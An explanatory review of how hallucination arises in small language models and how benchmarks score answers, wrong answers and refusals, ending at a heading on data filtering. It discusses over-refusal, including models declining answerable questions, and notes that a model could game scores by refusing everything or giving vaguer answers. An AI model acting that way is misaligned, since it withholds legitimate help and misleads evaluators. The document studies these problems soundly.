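# Reducing hallucination in small language models through training and filtering, and measuring the result

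## What hallucination means and why small models are prone to it

A language model writes by predicting, a piece at a time, which words are likely to come next, and the resulting text is nearly always fluent but sometimes false. A *hallucination* is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the text supplied with the question. Models of every size hallucinate. Small models, which developers often build to run on a phone or laptop, are especially prone to it because they store far fewer facts than the large models behind commercial chatbots. Developers can reduce hallucination through the text they train on and the behaviour they reward. Judging whether they have succeeded takes more care, because the hallucination rate can fall when a model gets better at separating questions it can answer correctly from those it can't, or merely when it answers fewer questions.

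### Errors of memory and errors about a text

Researchers use the word "hallucination" loosely. Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, point out that many definitions concern output unfaithful to a source text, while everyday use now includes factual errors of all sorts. A recent survey by Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), *Hallucinations in LLMs*, adds logical contradictions. Anyone trying to reduce hallucination has to distinguish unfaithfulness to a source from factual error, because the two need different tests and different training.

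Sometimes a model faces a *closed-book question*, which it must answer from memory, without documents or a search engine. For example, when OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it gave three different titles, all wrong (OpenAI, *Why language models hallucinate*, 2025).

In the other case, the user supplies the facts. Suppose someone pastes in a clinic's leaflet, which lists opening hours from Monday to Friday, and asks for a summary. If the summary adds that the clinic opens on Saturday mornings, it lacks *grounding*, which means that the supplied text supports every claim in the answer. The summary fails even if the Saturday hours are true, because the reader will assume they came from the leaflet. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) calls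 errors about the world extrinsic and contradictions of a source text intrinsic. The Saturday hours don't clearly fit either label, since they may be true and don't contradict the leaflet.

Errors of memory also differ in whether they repeat. A model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the right protein variant on one attempt and a wrong one on the next, when only the random seed has changed. Farquhar and colleagues separate such arbitrary answers from errors that a model repeats every time because its training text contained them. Asking the same question several times can expose an arbitrary answer, but not a misconception that the model has learned well.

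### Small models and how developers train them

The size of a model is its number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. There is no agreed cut-off for a small model, but a limit of about ten billion parameters includes most models meant for a phone or laptop. On its page for Qwen3.5 9B, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis classes open models with up to 4 billion parameters as "tiny" and those with 4 to 40 billion as "small". MiniCPM5-2B, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that Artificial Analysis (2026) tested in September, is small under the ten-billion limit and tiny under the firm's classes.

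Training starts with *pretraining*, in which the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to the actual next word. The model acquires most of its knowledge at this stage, along with the text's errors and outdated claims, as *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* notes. The result is a *base model*, which continues text but does not consistently answer questions or decline to answer them.

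*Supervised fine-tuning* continues the process on a much smaller set of example questions, paired with the responses the developer wants. If some of those responses are "I don't know", the model can learn to decline, which researchers call *abstention* or refusal. *Preference optimization* uses pairs of responses to the same question and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own responses, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, so the scoring rule determines whether guessing is rewarded. *Distillation* trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher, usually a larger model, or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each next word. This is an efficient way to pass on skill, but one risk is that the student copies the teacher's confident tone on subjects where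 it lacks the teacher's knowledge.

### Why pretraining produces false statements

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give the most developed account of where errors of memory come from. They argue that pretraining leads to false statements even if the training text contains none, and that the usual tests then reward models for continuing to make them. The paper, published in *Nature*, is a revised version of their *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

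The mathematics starts from the observation that any language model can double as a judge of truth. Fix a threshold, and count a response as valid if the model gives it a probability above that threshold. Now build a test in which half the responses are true and half are falsehoods picked at random, and set the threshold at one divided by the number of possible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that

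error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate on the true-or-false test) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false responses. The last term, δ, measures a failure of *calibration*, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Specifically, it is the gap between the probability that the model gives to all responses above the threshold and the probability that the training text gives them.

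The factor of two arises because a falsehood above the threshold appears in the model's output at least twice as often as it counts in the test. True responses below the threshold contribute to the error rate differently. The training text gives them some share of the total probability, and a calibrated model must place about the same share below the threshold, where nearly all responses are false. Pretraining keeps δ small, because if δ were large, simply scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the model's predictions.

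So a model will generate falsehoods wherever it could not have recognised them. Spelling follows patterns, and models learn it. Birthdays follow none.

A training set might contain 1,000 mentions of birthdays, with 800 about a hundred famous people, mentioned eight times each, and 200 about people who appear once. The *singleton rate*, the share of mentions whose subject appears only once, is then 20%. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, this is roughly the probability that the next mention from the same source will be about someone new. About 200 of the next 1,000 birthday questions will therefore be about people absent from the training set, and any date given for them has a one-in-365 chance of being right. A base model that gives dates as freely as its training text does will be wrong on close to 20% of the questions. These unavoidable errors are about people who never appear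 in the training set, and the people who appear once are used only to estimate how many such errors to expect.

The formal version holds with 99% probability and subtracts three corrections from the singleton rate: 2/|E|, where |E| is 364 for birthdays; a sampling term of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples; and δ. With 1,000 examples, the sampling term exceeds 1, so the lower bound is negative and uninformative. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration (δ = 0), the lower bound is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million.

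The result depends on several assumptions. The training text contains no errors, and the test questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. Each question has one correct answer, written in one way, and that answer is random, so no other fact helps to infer it. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the assumptions don't hold, which is plausible when the training text contains mistakes. But errors can be fewer when the answers aren't random. A person's name is often a clue to their nationality or decade of birth, and a model that uses such clues can have an error rate below the floor on questions of that kind.

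### Tests of the argument and ways around it

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship experimentally in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained very simple models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on samples of 10,000 film facts, and varied how often facts repeated. As the share of facts that appeared only once went from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose almost linearly from about 0 to about 50%. That is half of what perfect calibration would imply, which fits the theory because miscalibration also rose with the share of facts seen only once.

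They then deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating some training examples, which made the models overconfident about those facts. Repeating as little as 5% of the examples reduced hallucination by up to 40%, and the effect was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. The experiments, which also covered fine-tuned transformers (the architecture of current language models), used narrow, artificial sets of facts, so they are better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the reduction in a real model.

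Giving up calibration does not by itself let a developer escape the floor, according to Das and Srivastava's *Innovation* (2026). They use the framework of Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which has no independent notion of truth. A fact is anything the source of the training text could produce, so every training statement counts as true, and all unseen statements are assumed equally likely to be facts. Within this framework, Das and Srivastava show that hallucination depends on innovation, their term for the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. A model can hallucinate only if it innovates, and if it does innovate, it will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More data alone does not prevent this. Miscalibration helps only when it pulls the model back towards what it has seen, which is probably what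 the repeated examples did for Miao and Kearns.

A model can also avoid errors by declining to answer, and one that replies "I don't know" to everything makes none. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that hallucination is inevitable. Its lower bound on errors applies to calibrated base models, and Kalai and colleagues expect a well-trained final model to be poorly calibrated in their sense because it has stopped producing falsehoods.

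### Why guessing survives later training

Kalai and colleagues argue that many models still guess, even if later training can teach them to decline, because developers choose between models by *accuracy*, the number of correct answers divided by all questions. Under that measure, a refusal scores zero, while a guess with any chance of being right scores above zero on average. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, only one gave even slight credit for expressing uncertainty.

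A simple safeguard illustrates the effect. The model answers each question twice and declines if the two answers disagree. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, this lowered the error rate of all four large models tested. It also lowered accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. A penalty for wrong answers removes the incentive to guess if it is large enough that guessing lowers the expected score.

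Results from two OpenAI models of undisclosed size show that a model's error rate depends on how often it guesses as well as on how much it knows. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined almost none. GPT-5-mini answered only 16.0% correctly, but it answered just 20.8% wrongly and declined the remaining 63.2%. When Kalai and colleagues added an instruction that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's, and its error rate rose to 76.7%. The two models knew about equally much, and GPT-5-mini had made fewer errors at first because it declined more often.

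The same figures indicate how well GPT-5-mini judged which questions to answer. Without the instruction, it was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer. With the instruction, it answered another 62 questions per hundred and its accuracy rose by about 6 points. Assuming its other answers didn't change between the two runs, it would have got right roughly 9% of the questions it had declined. Most of its refusals therefore avoided wrong answers, though a few lost correct ones.

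Yona and colleagues doubt that incentives fully explain hallucination. They distinguish calibration from *discrimination*, the ability to tell which answers are wrong. A model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination. One measure of discrimination is the probability that a correct answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The published values they collected for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation of a model at 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant losing 52% of the correct answers. At 0.85, the loss was still about 28%. If this is right, better scoring rules can lead a model to decline questions, but some of those will be questions it could have answered correctly, a problem called *over-refusal*.

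### What changes with size

The singleton bound holds for a base model of any size, so it cannot explain why small models do worse. Size matters for a different kind of error, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to poor models, where the network fails to reproduce facts that appear many times in the training text. They suggest this is one reason models invent book and article references, even though authors and libraries repeat the real ones across the web. A network can store only a limited amount per parameter, so a small one loses many facts that a larger one trained on the same text would keep. More questions then fall beyond its *knowledge boundary*, the line between what it can answer reliably from memory and what it cannot.

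How the model responds beyond that line is a separate matter. In OpenAI's example of a question in Māori, a model that knows no Māori can decline, while one that knows a little has to estimate how reliable its answer is. Small size may even make a model's limits easier to recognise, at least on subjects it knows nothing about, but subjects it has only partly learned are harder.

The benchmark AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, measures what a model knows separately from how it responds when it lacks the answer. Models answer 6,000 difficult closed-book questions under the instruction that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. The *hallucination rate* is wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, so it measures how often a model answers wrongly when it lacks the correct answer. The *net score* is correct answers minus wrong ones, as a percentage of all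 questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) found in *AA-Omniscience* that, among models with published weights, accuracy clearly rises with parameter count but larger models do not consistently hallucinate less. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 had a better net score than other models of similar or larger size.

The figures that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in March for Alibaba's small Qwen3.5 models fit this pattern. The table compares them with Jackson and colleagues' figures for two commercial models of undisclosed size. The wrong-answer column, the 9B model's accuracy and the commercial models' net scores were calculated from the published numbers.

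| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 12.8% | 80% | about 70% | −57 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | about 14% | 82% | about 70% | −56 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about 22% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | about 49% | about −10 |

GPT-5 answered three times as many questions correctly as the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, but when it lacked the answer, it guessed instead of declining to answer just as often. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only slightly more questions correctly than the Qwen models but guessed far less. Increasing Qwen's size from 4 to 9 billion parameters raised its accuracy by a point or two and did not reduce its guessing.

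General ability does not predict either quantity well. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Qwen3.5 27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B, both above the ten-billion-parameter cutoff, matched GPT-5 on its index of overall intelligence but had net scores of −42 and −45, compared with −10 for GPT-5 at its medium setting. Reasoning and coding skills seem to require fewer parameters than factual knowledge does.

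The best large models have improved greatly since the first round of tests, when only three models had a net score above zero and the highest was 4.8. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 and Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%. These results are not directly comparable with the small-model figures above, because the October revision removed questions that had become too easy and lowered most scores. But a rate of 4% is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models must guess when they do not know. The practical problem for small models is whether one with a tenth of the knowledge can learn to decline questions it can't answer without also declining many that it can.

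Reducing hallucination in a small model starts with measurement, because a developer who tracks only accuracy will end up training the model to guess. The next step is filtering the training data, since pretraining determines most of what the model can know and a small model has limited capacity. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then shape how the model responds to questions beyond its knowledge. The final test has to use questions unlike those in the training set, and it has to count the correct answers the model no longer gives as well as the errors it avoids.

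## Scoring answers and refusals when the model works from memory

Accuracy treats wrong answers and refusals alike, so a test for hallucination needs a different formula for combining correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. The choice of formula matters most for small models, because they nearly always answer hard questions wrongly or refuse, and the formula determines how those two outcomes compare.

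### How AA-Omniscience works

The questions in AA-Omniscience cover 42 topics in six fields: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues produced the original 6,000 questions with an automated pipeline built on OpenAI's GPT-5. The pipeline took facts from authoritative, recent publications, turned each into a question with one short answer, and then revised or discarded any questions that were ambiguous or depended on the wording of one source. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the pipeline narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020, and it dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation last changed. Jackson and colleagues tested models from many leading laboratories on the questions and used the results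 to keep the set difficult.

The instructions, besides inviting the model to admit ignorance, name the topic and ask for the answer without an explanation.

A second model, the *grader*, compares each response with a reference answer and assigns one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. A response of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct because it is accurate but not precise enough, and "28.0" is wrong. If the tested model replies that it can't be certain without a reference table, the response counts as not attempted.

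If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and abstaining responses, then

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Partly correct answers count as zero in the net score, but they lower the hallucination rate because they appear in its denominator and not in its numerator. A model could therefore improve on both measures by learning to give vaguer answers in place of wrong ones, without declining any questions.

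Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the October 2026 revision, version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The firm removed the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published with the first version, corrected ambiguous questions, and added new ones. It has again published part of the set so that developers can test their own models. Artificial Analysis reports that across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, and the public scores were 0.2 points lower on average. The public questions are therefore a good substitute for the full set, at least for now, but the firm made that comparison at launch, before developers could train on them.

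In the autumn 2026 results, Gemini 4 Carbon came first with a net score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but the formulas above imply that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which is a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon answered fewer questions correctly but scored higher because it guessed much less. Its hallucination rate was 11%, which implies an accuracy of about 59% and wrong answers to only about 5% of the questions.

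### Three models on 1,000 questions

Suppose three models take a test of 1,000 questions. Model A answers every question, Model B declines most, and Model C declines all.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 850 | 0 | 15% | 100% | −70 |
| B | 120 | 180 | 700 | 12% | 20.5% | −6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

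Model C is useless, yet it has the best hallucination rate and the best net score. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that in their first round of tests, a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth of 36. They add that no real model came close to declining everything, since the one that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions and the next attempted 65%. But those models came from developers who had other reasons to make them answer, a safeguard that is missing when someone fine-tunes a small model to raise its net score.

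The firm's overall intelligence index has a similar weakness. It leaves out the net score and weights accuracy at 10% and the *non-hallucination rate*, which is one minus the hallucination rate, at 5%. Model A would earn 1.5 points from the two together, Model B 5.2 and Model C 5.0. A model that never declines would need an accuracy above 50% to earn more points from these two measures than a model that always declines.

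Suppose that Model B is Model A after further training, which raised its net score by 64 points. If Model A had instead declined 700 questions at random, it would have kept about 45 correct answers and 255 wrong ones, for a net score of −21. So 49 of the 64 points come from answering fewer questions, and the other 15 from choosing better which ones to answer. The hallucination rate distinguishes Model B from random refusal even less clearly, at 20.5% and 27% respectively.

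### What a wrong answer should cost

The net score subtracts one point for a wrong answer, but in some uses an error does far more harm than a correct answer does good. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −L. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can expect

p − L(1 − p)

points from giving it. This is above zero when p > L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for the penalty:

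L = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, which produces the net score, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. For a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* mistakenly prints 2, which would correspond to a threshold of two thirds, and *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects it.

At t = 0.75, Model A scores 150 − 3 × 850 = −2,400, or −240 per hundred questions. Model B scores 120 − 3 × 180 = −420, or −42 per hundred. Model C still scores 0. Model B is right on only 40% of the questions it attempts, so on average its answers lose points at either threshold. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might use a penalty of 0.5, which corresponds to a threshold of one third. Model B would then score +3 per hundred, more than Model C.

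If none of a model's answers reaches the threshold, its best policy is to decline every question, and zero is a fair score. But a model that could answer many questions correctly would also score zero if it had learned to refuse them all.

The same rule appears in several forms. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal, which is the rule above multiplied by 1 − t. At a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one scores −0.85. This scaling keeps scores between −1 and 1 however strict the threshold is. One prompt in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.75 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. The incentives are again those of t = 0.75, but Model C would now score 75%, Model B 64.5% and Model A 15%, so a published score is hard to interpret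 without knowing which response scores zero.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating the threshold and the penalty in the instructions. Testers could then run one model at several thresholds and check that it declines more often as the penalty rises. Models often fail that check. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), the researchers varied the penalty in the prompt and compared each decision with the one implied by the model's stated confidence. The models kept answering even when the penalty for an error was far larger than the reward for a correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes a similar failure in earlier models trained on varying targets, whose hallucination rate barely changed from one target to another.

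### Error, coverage and calibration

A score at one threshold depends on how well the model ranks its answers and how confident it must be to answer. To examine the ranking alone, a tester can make the model answer every question and record a confidence for each answer. The confidence might be the probability the model gives to its own words, the share of repeated attempts that agree, or a number the model states. The tester sorts the answers from most to least confident and calculates the error rate among the top tenth, the top fifth and so on. The tester then plots these error rates as a curve against *coverage*, the share of questions the model attempts.

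Model A's curve ends at an 85% error rate at full coverage. If its confidence is uninformative, the curve is flat at 85%, because declining questions at random removes correct and wrong answers in equal proportion. If its confidence ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, the error rate is zero up to 15% coverage and then climbs as wrong answers are included. It reaches 50% at 30% coverage, where only 150 of the 300 answers can be correct. Model B's error rate at that coverage is 60%. If both models would get the same questions right when answering all of them, Model B's choice of which to answer is much closer to perfect than to random.

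A model that has learned to write "I don't know" gives only one point on the curve of error rate against coverage, but the developer can still compare that point with the curve of the same model before training. If the earlier model, with a simple cut-off on its confidence, already had the same error rate of 60% at 30% coverage, the training has taught the model to refuse using information it already had. That is useful, but the model has not become better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

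*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* reports the area under a closely related curve, which plots accuracy against the share of answers rejected. The area is larger when wrong answers tend to have lower confidence, but it also grows when the model is more accurate. Comparing two models with different accuracy therefore requires either the whole curves or a measure of discrimination.

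*Calibration error* measures how far a model's confidence figures are from its actual accuracy. The usual method groups answers by confidence, finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose Model A gives 200 answers with 90% confidence and gets 80 right, then gives another 800 with 20% confidence and gets 70 right. The gaps are 50 and 11.25 points, so the calibration error is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 11.25 = 19 points.

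If this model followed the rule for t = 0.75, it would give the 200 answers it rated at 90% and lose 28 points per hundred questions. With the correct figure of 40%, it would have declined them all and scored zero. Correcting the figures would remove the calibration error without changing the order of the answers, so the curve would not change. A model needs good calibration to follow a stated threshold, but the number of correct answers it can keep at a given error rate depends on how it ranks them.

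### What counts as a good refusal

OpenAI designed SimpleQA to be hard for leading models, and *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) reported scores below 50% on it for GPT-4o and Claude. Many of the questions are repetitive, and 119 are about when Colombian municipalities were founded. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set from 4,326 questions to 1,000 by removing near-duplicates and questions with conflicting sources, and by balancing the topics and types of answer.

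They kept SimpleQA's main measure, F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions that the model answers correctly. It simplifies to

F1 = 2 × correct / (all questions + attempted questions)

Model A's F1 is 15%, Model B's is 18.5% and Model C's is 0%, so refusing every question is no longer an advantage. But F1 is a much weaker deterrent to guessing. Answering one more question raises a model's expected F1 whenever the chance of being right is more than half its current F1, so the threshold is lowest for the lowest-scoring models. A model at 15% gains from any guess with more than a 7.5% chance of being right, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led the original ranking with 55.6%, needed a chance of about 28% to break even.

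In the published results, two models with almost the same F1 differed widely in how often they answered wrongly. Claude Opus 4 had an F1 of 28.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 28.2%. Opus attempted 35.5% of the questions and got 19.2% of all questions right, while Flash attempted 96.9% and got 27.8% right. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones would have given Opus a net score of about +3 and Flash about −41.

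*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) counts a refusal as an error on one test and as the right response on another. For the first test, a language model writes 5,000 new short questions from Wikipedia pages for each evaluation, which makes them hard to train on in advance. Since most models have trained on Wikipedia, Bang and colleagues assume that the answer was in the training data and call every refusal a *false refusal*. The hallucination rate is the share of attempted questions that the model answers wrongly. The second test asks about things that don't exist, such as an animal called "Penapis lusitanica" or a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of these prompts to which the model responds as if the thing were real.

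The table gives the results for the four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The last two columns come from applying the AA-Omniscience formulas to the figures for the Wikipedia questions.

| Model | False refusal | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of attempted questions | False acceptance | AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 9% | 48% | 13% | 9% | about +1 |
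| Gemma 2 9B | 23% | 19% | 76% | 40% | 72% | −40 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 8% | 17% | 81% | 86% | 91% | −58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14% | 13% | 85% | 49% | 84% | −61 |

On the same responses, Llama 3.1 8B has a hallucination rate of 48% by one definition and 9% by the AA-Omniscience definition. The higher figure is the chance that an answer the model gives is wrong. The AA-Omniscience figure is low because the model declined five questions in six.

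Those refusals may not have been mistakes, despite the name "false refusal". A model, especially a small one, may not retain a fact that was in its training text. Bang and colleagues did not test whether the model could have answered the questions it declined, so the figure does not measure over-refusal. Llama's low false acceptance rate also does not prove that it can recognise invented things. It declined 83% of the questions about real facts and about 87% of the prompts about invented things. The two sets of prompts differ in form, so the comparison is rough, but a model that declined almost everything would produce much the same pattern. The Gemma models showed an extreme version of this pattern, declining every prompt about invented medicines but also declining to discuss real ones.

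*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests refusals on questions that are themselves flawed, such as how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight isn't given. The benchmark draws on 20 datasets with over 35,000 such questions. Some lack necessary details, leave the user's intention unclear or rest on a false premise. Others are subjective, have no known answer or concern events after the model's training. Any response that avoids a definite answer counts as a refusal, including one that points out the missing weight.

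The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. Model C would score 100%. Kirichenko and colleagues also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, but they focused on recall because precision was generally high. That is reasonable for models as their developers released them, but training a model to refuse is more likely to lower its precision than its recall.

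Size made almost no difference to recall among Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters. Training for step-by-step reasoning lowered recall by 24% on average, and the models often invented the missing details. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have an internal representation of whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it isn't. If so, they fail partly because they don't act on what they detect.

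### Questions the model cannot answer and questions nobody could

A model can be good at spotting defective questions and still guess whenever it doesn't know the answer to a sound one. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures separately how well models recognize each case. Its benchmark, UA-Bench, has about 3,500 questions from six datasets. The model must either answer each question or label it "data uncertain", if the question is ambiguous or lacks information, or "model uncertain", if the question has an answer the model can't produce. A program could respond to the first label by asking the user for details and to the second by searching the web.

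The defective questions are the same for every model, but the questions beyond a model's ability vary by model because they are the answerable ones it fails. Ren and colleagues scale the two groups of questions to equal size, then compute an F1 for each label, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Recall for "model uncertain" is the share of the model's failures on answerable questions that it gives this label. Precision falls when the model applies the label to defective questions.

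These are the results for Alibaba's Qwen3 models on the questions that depend on knowledge, without step-by-step reasoning mode:

| Model | Accuracy | F1, "data uncertain" | F1, "model uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.7% | 44.9 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 6.1% | 67.6 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.4% | 69.8 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 8.0% | 74.0 | 55.2 |

The 8-billion-parameter model identified defective questions almost as well as the one four times its size, which fits the finding from AbstentionBench. But it almost never indicated that it couldn't answer a sound question. A developer who tested it only on defective questions would wrongly conclude that it reliably indicates when it can't answer.

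When models abstained, they often gave the wrong reason. One question was about the phrase in a joke that someone removed from Wikipedia's "Dragon" page on a leap day before 2008. Models that lacked the answer frequently called the question vague or unverifiable, though it is neither. Models made the opposite error on a problem about two chocolate makers that omits how much either of them makes. They introduced symbols for the missing quantities, failed to solve for them, and attributed the failure to their own limited ability rather than to the missing information.

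Ren and colleagues also trained two of the small models by reinforcement learning on 5,000 mathematics problems, some of which they had made extremely hard or stripped of necessary information. The reward was 1 for a correct answer or label, 0 for wrongly choosing "model uncertain", and −1 for anything else. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the "model uncertain" F1 on knowledge questions rose from 7.6 to 20.7, and accuracy rose from 6.1% to 7.0%. Training on answerable problems alone reduced that F1 to 1.7. The improvement carried over from mathematics to factual questions without lowering accuracy, but at an F1 of 20.7 the model still misjudged most of its failures.

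### Grader error and prompt wording

All these figures depend on a grader. Bang and colleagues checked theirs against human judgement and found it 97% accurate at recognising refusals and 96% accurate at judging answers. Kirichenko and colleagues' grader, a small model, was 88% accurate at recognising abstention.

Even a small grading error rate can distort a weak model's measured accuracy, because the model gives so many wrong answers that the grader could mark as correct. Suppose a grader misjudges 5% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. It marks about 8 of Model A's 150 correct answers as wrong and about 43 of its wrong answers as correct, so the model's measured accuracy is 18.5% instead of 15%. If the model's true accuracy were 3%, its measured accuracy would be 7.7%, and most of the answers marked as correct would be wrong.

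Haas and colleagues looked for such mistakes by having the grader mark each response ten times, with a high degree of randomness, and reading the cases where the marks disagreed most. The difficult responses included approximate numbers, correct answers with extra information, and claims that the information doesn't exist. They gave numerical answers an explicit range, so 8,333 is now acceptable for a question about UN volunteers whose exact answer is 8,282. They also clarified that a hesitant response that settles on one answer is graded on that answer, while a list of candidates without a choice counts as not attempted.

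The grading instructions that Jackson and colleagues published are inconsistent in places. They require numbers to match to the last significant figure, but accept 1.75 metres for a person whose height is 1.73 metres. They also count "1.5" as wrong when the reference is NumPy version 1.5.0, on the grounds that the answer is correct but incomplete, which sounds more like the definition of a partly correct answer.

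Changing the grader can also shift scores. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Gemini 3 Flash Preview with GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader for AA-Omniscience and upgraded the graders of two other tests. Most models' scores on the overall index changed by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7. The effect on AA-Omniscience alone may have been larger or smaller. A developer comparing a model before and after training should grade both sets of responses with the same grader and read a sample of the refusals.

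The wording of the prompt can matter more than any of this. Ren and colleagues tried several prompts on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that usually require web search. When GPT-5 mini had to answer, it got 21% right and 79% wrong. When it was allowed to say "I don't know", it did so 92% of the time, so its accuracy fell by at least 13 points. Allowing this had much less effect on Qwen3 4B Instruct, whose share of wrong answers fell only from about 92% to 84%. Results from one prompt therefore can't show how either model would behave under another.

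Kirichenko and colleagues also increased abstention with a carefully written system prompt, though they doubt that it improved the models' reasoning about uncertainty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* sensibly suggests stating the same threshold in several ways, as a confidence level and as point penalties. For a fine-tuned model, at least one wording should be new to it, because the model may have learned to decline only when it sees the instruction from its training.

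### Tests that are too hard for small models

Most of these benchmarks are meant to separate the best models, so their makers choose questions that those models find hard. Haas and colleagues favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong. UA-Bench has 1,165 knowledge questions with an answer, and Qwen3 1.7B answered 0.7% of them correctly, or about eight. If the model declined every question, it would lose only those eight. Such a test barely registers over-refusal, and almost any training that makes the model more reluctant to answer will look like progress.

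A small model needs a test that includes many questions it can answer. In HalluLens, Bang and colleagues sort Wikipedia pages into ten levels of difficulty, using the links between pages to estimate how prominent each subject is, and write equal numbers of questions from each level. A developer could concentrate on the easier levels. Older sets such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions no longer distinguish between the largest models, but they are probably still hard enough for models with a few billion parameters. However, their questions have been public for years and may be in the training data.

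Scores are also less precise when the test has fewer questions. With 1,000 questions, a net score like Model B's has a standard error of about 1.7 points from the choice of questions alone. With 600, the size of the first public AA-Omniscience set, it is about 2.2. Jackson and colleagues found very little variation when they ran the same models ten times, but repeated runs on the same questions don't measure how much the score would change with different ones. Two versions of a model can be compared more precisely by testing both on the same questions and counting how many answers changed from wrong to declined, and how many from correct to declined, than by comparing two separate scores.

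## Filtering the training data

A developer can filter data before pretraining and again before fine-tuning, but each stage needs a different filter. The pretraining filter should select the facts most worth storing in the model's limited memory. The fine-tuning filter should select examples that match what the model already knows, because fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can make a model give wrong answers to questions it used to get right.

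### How much a small model can store

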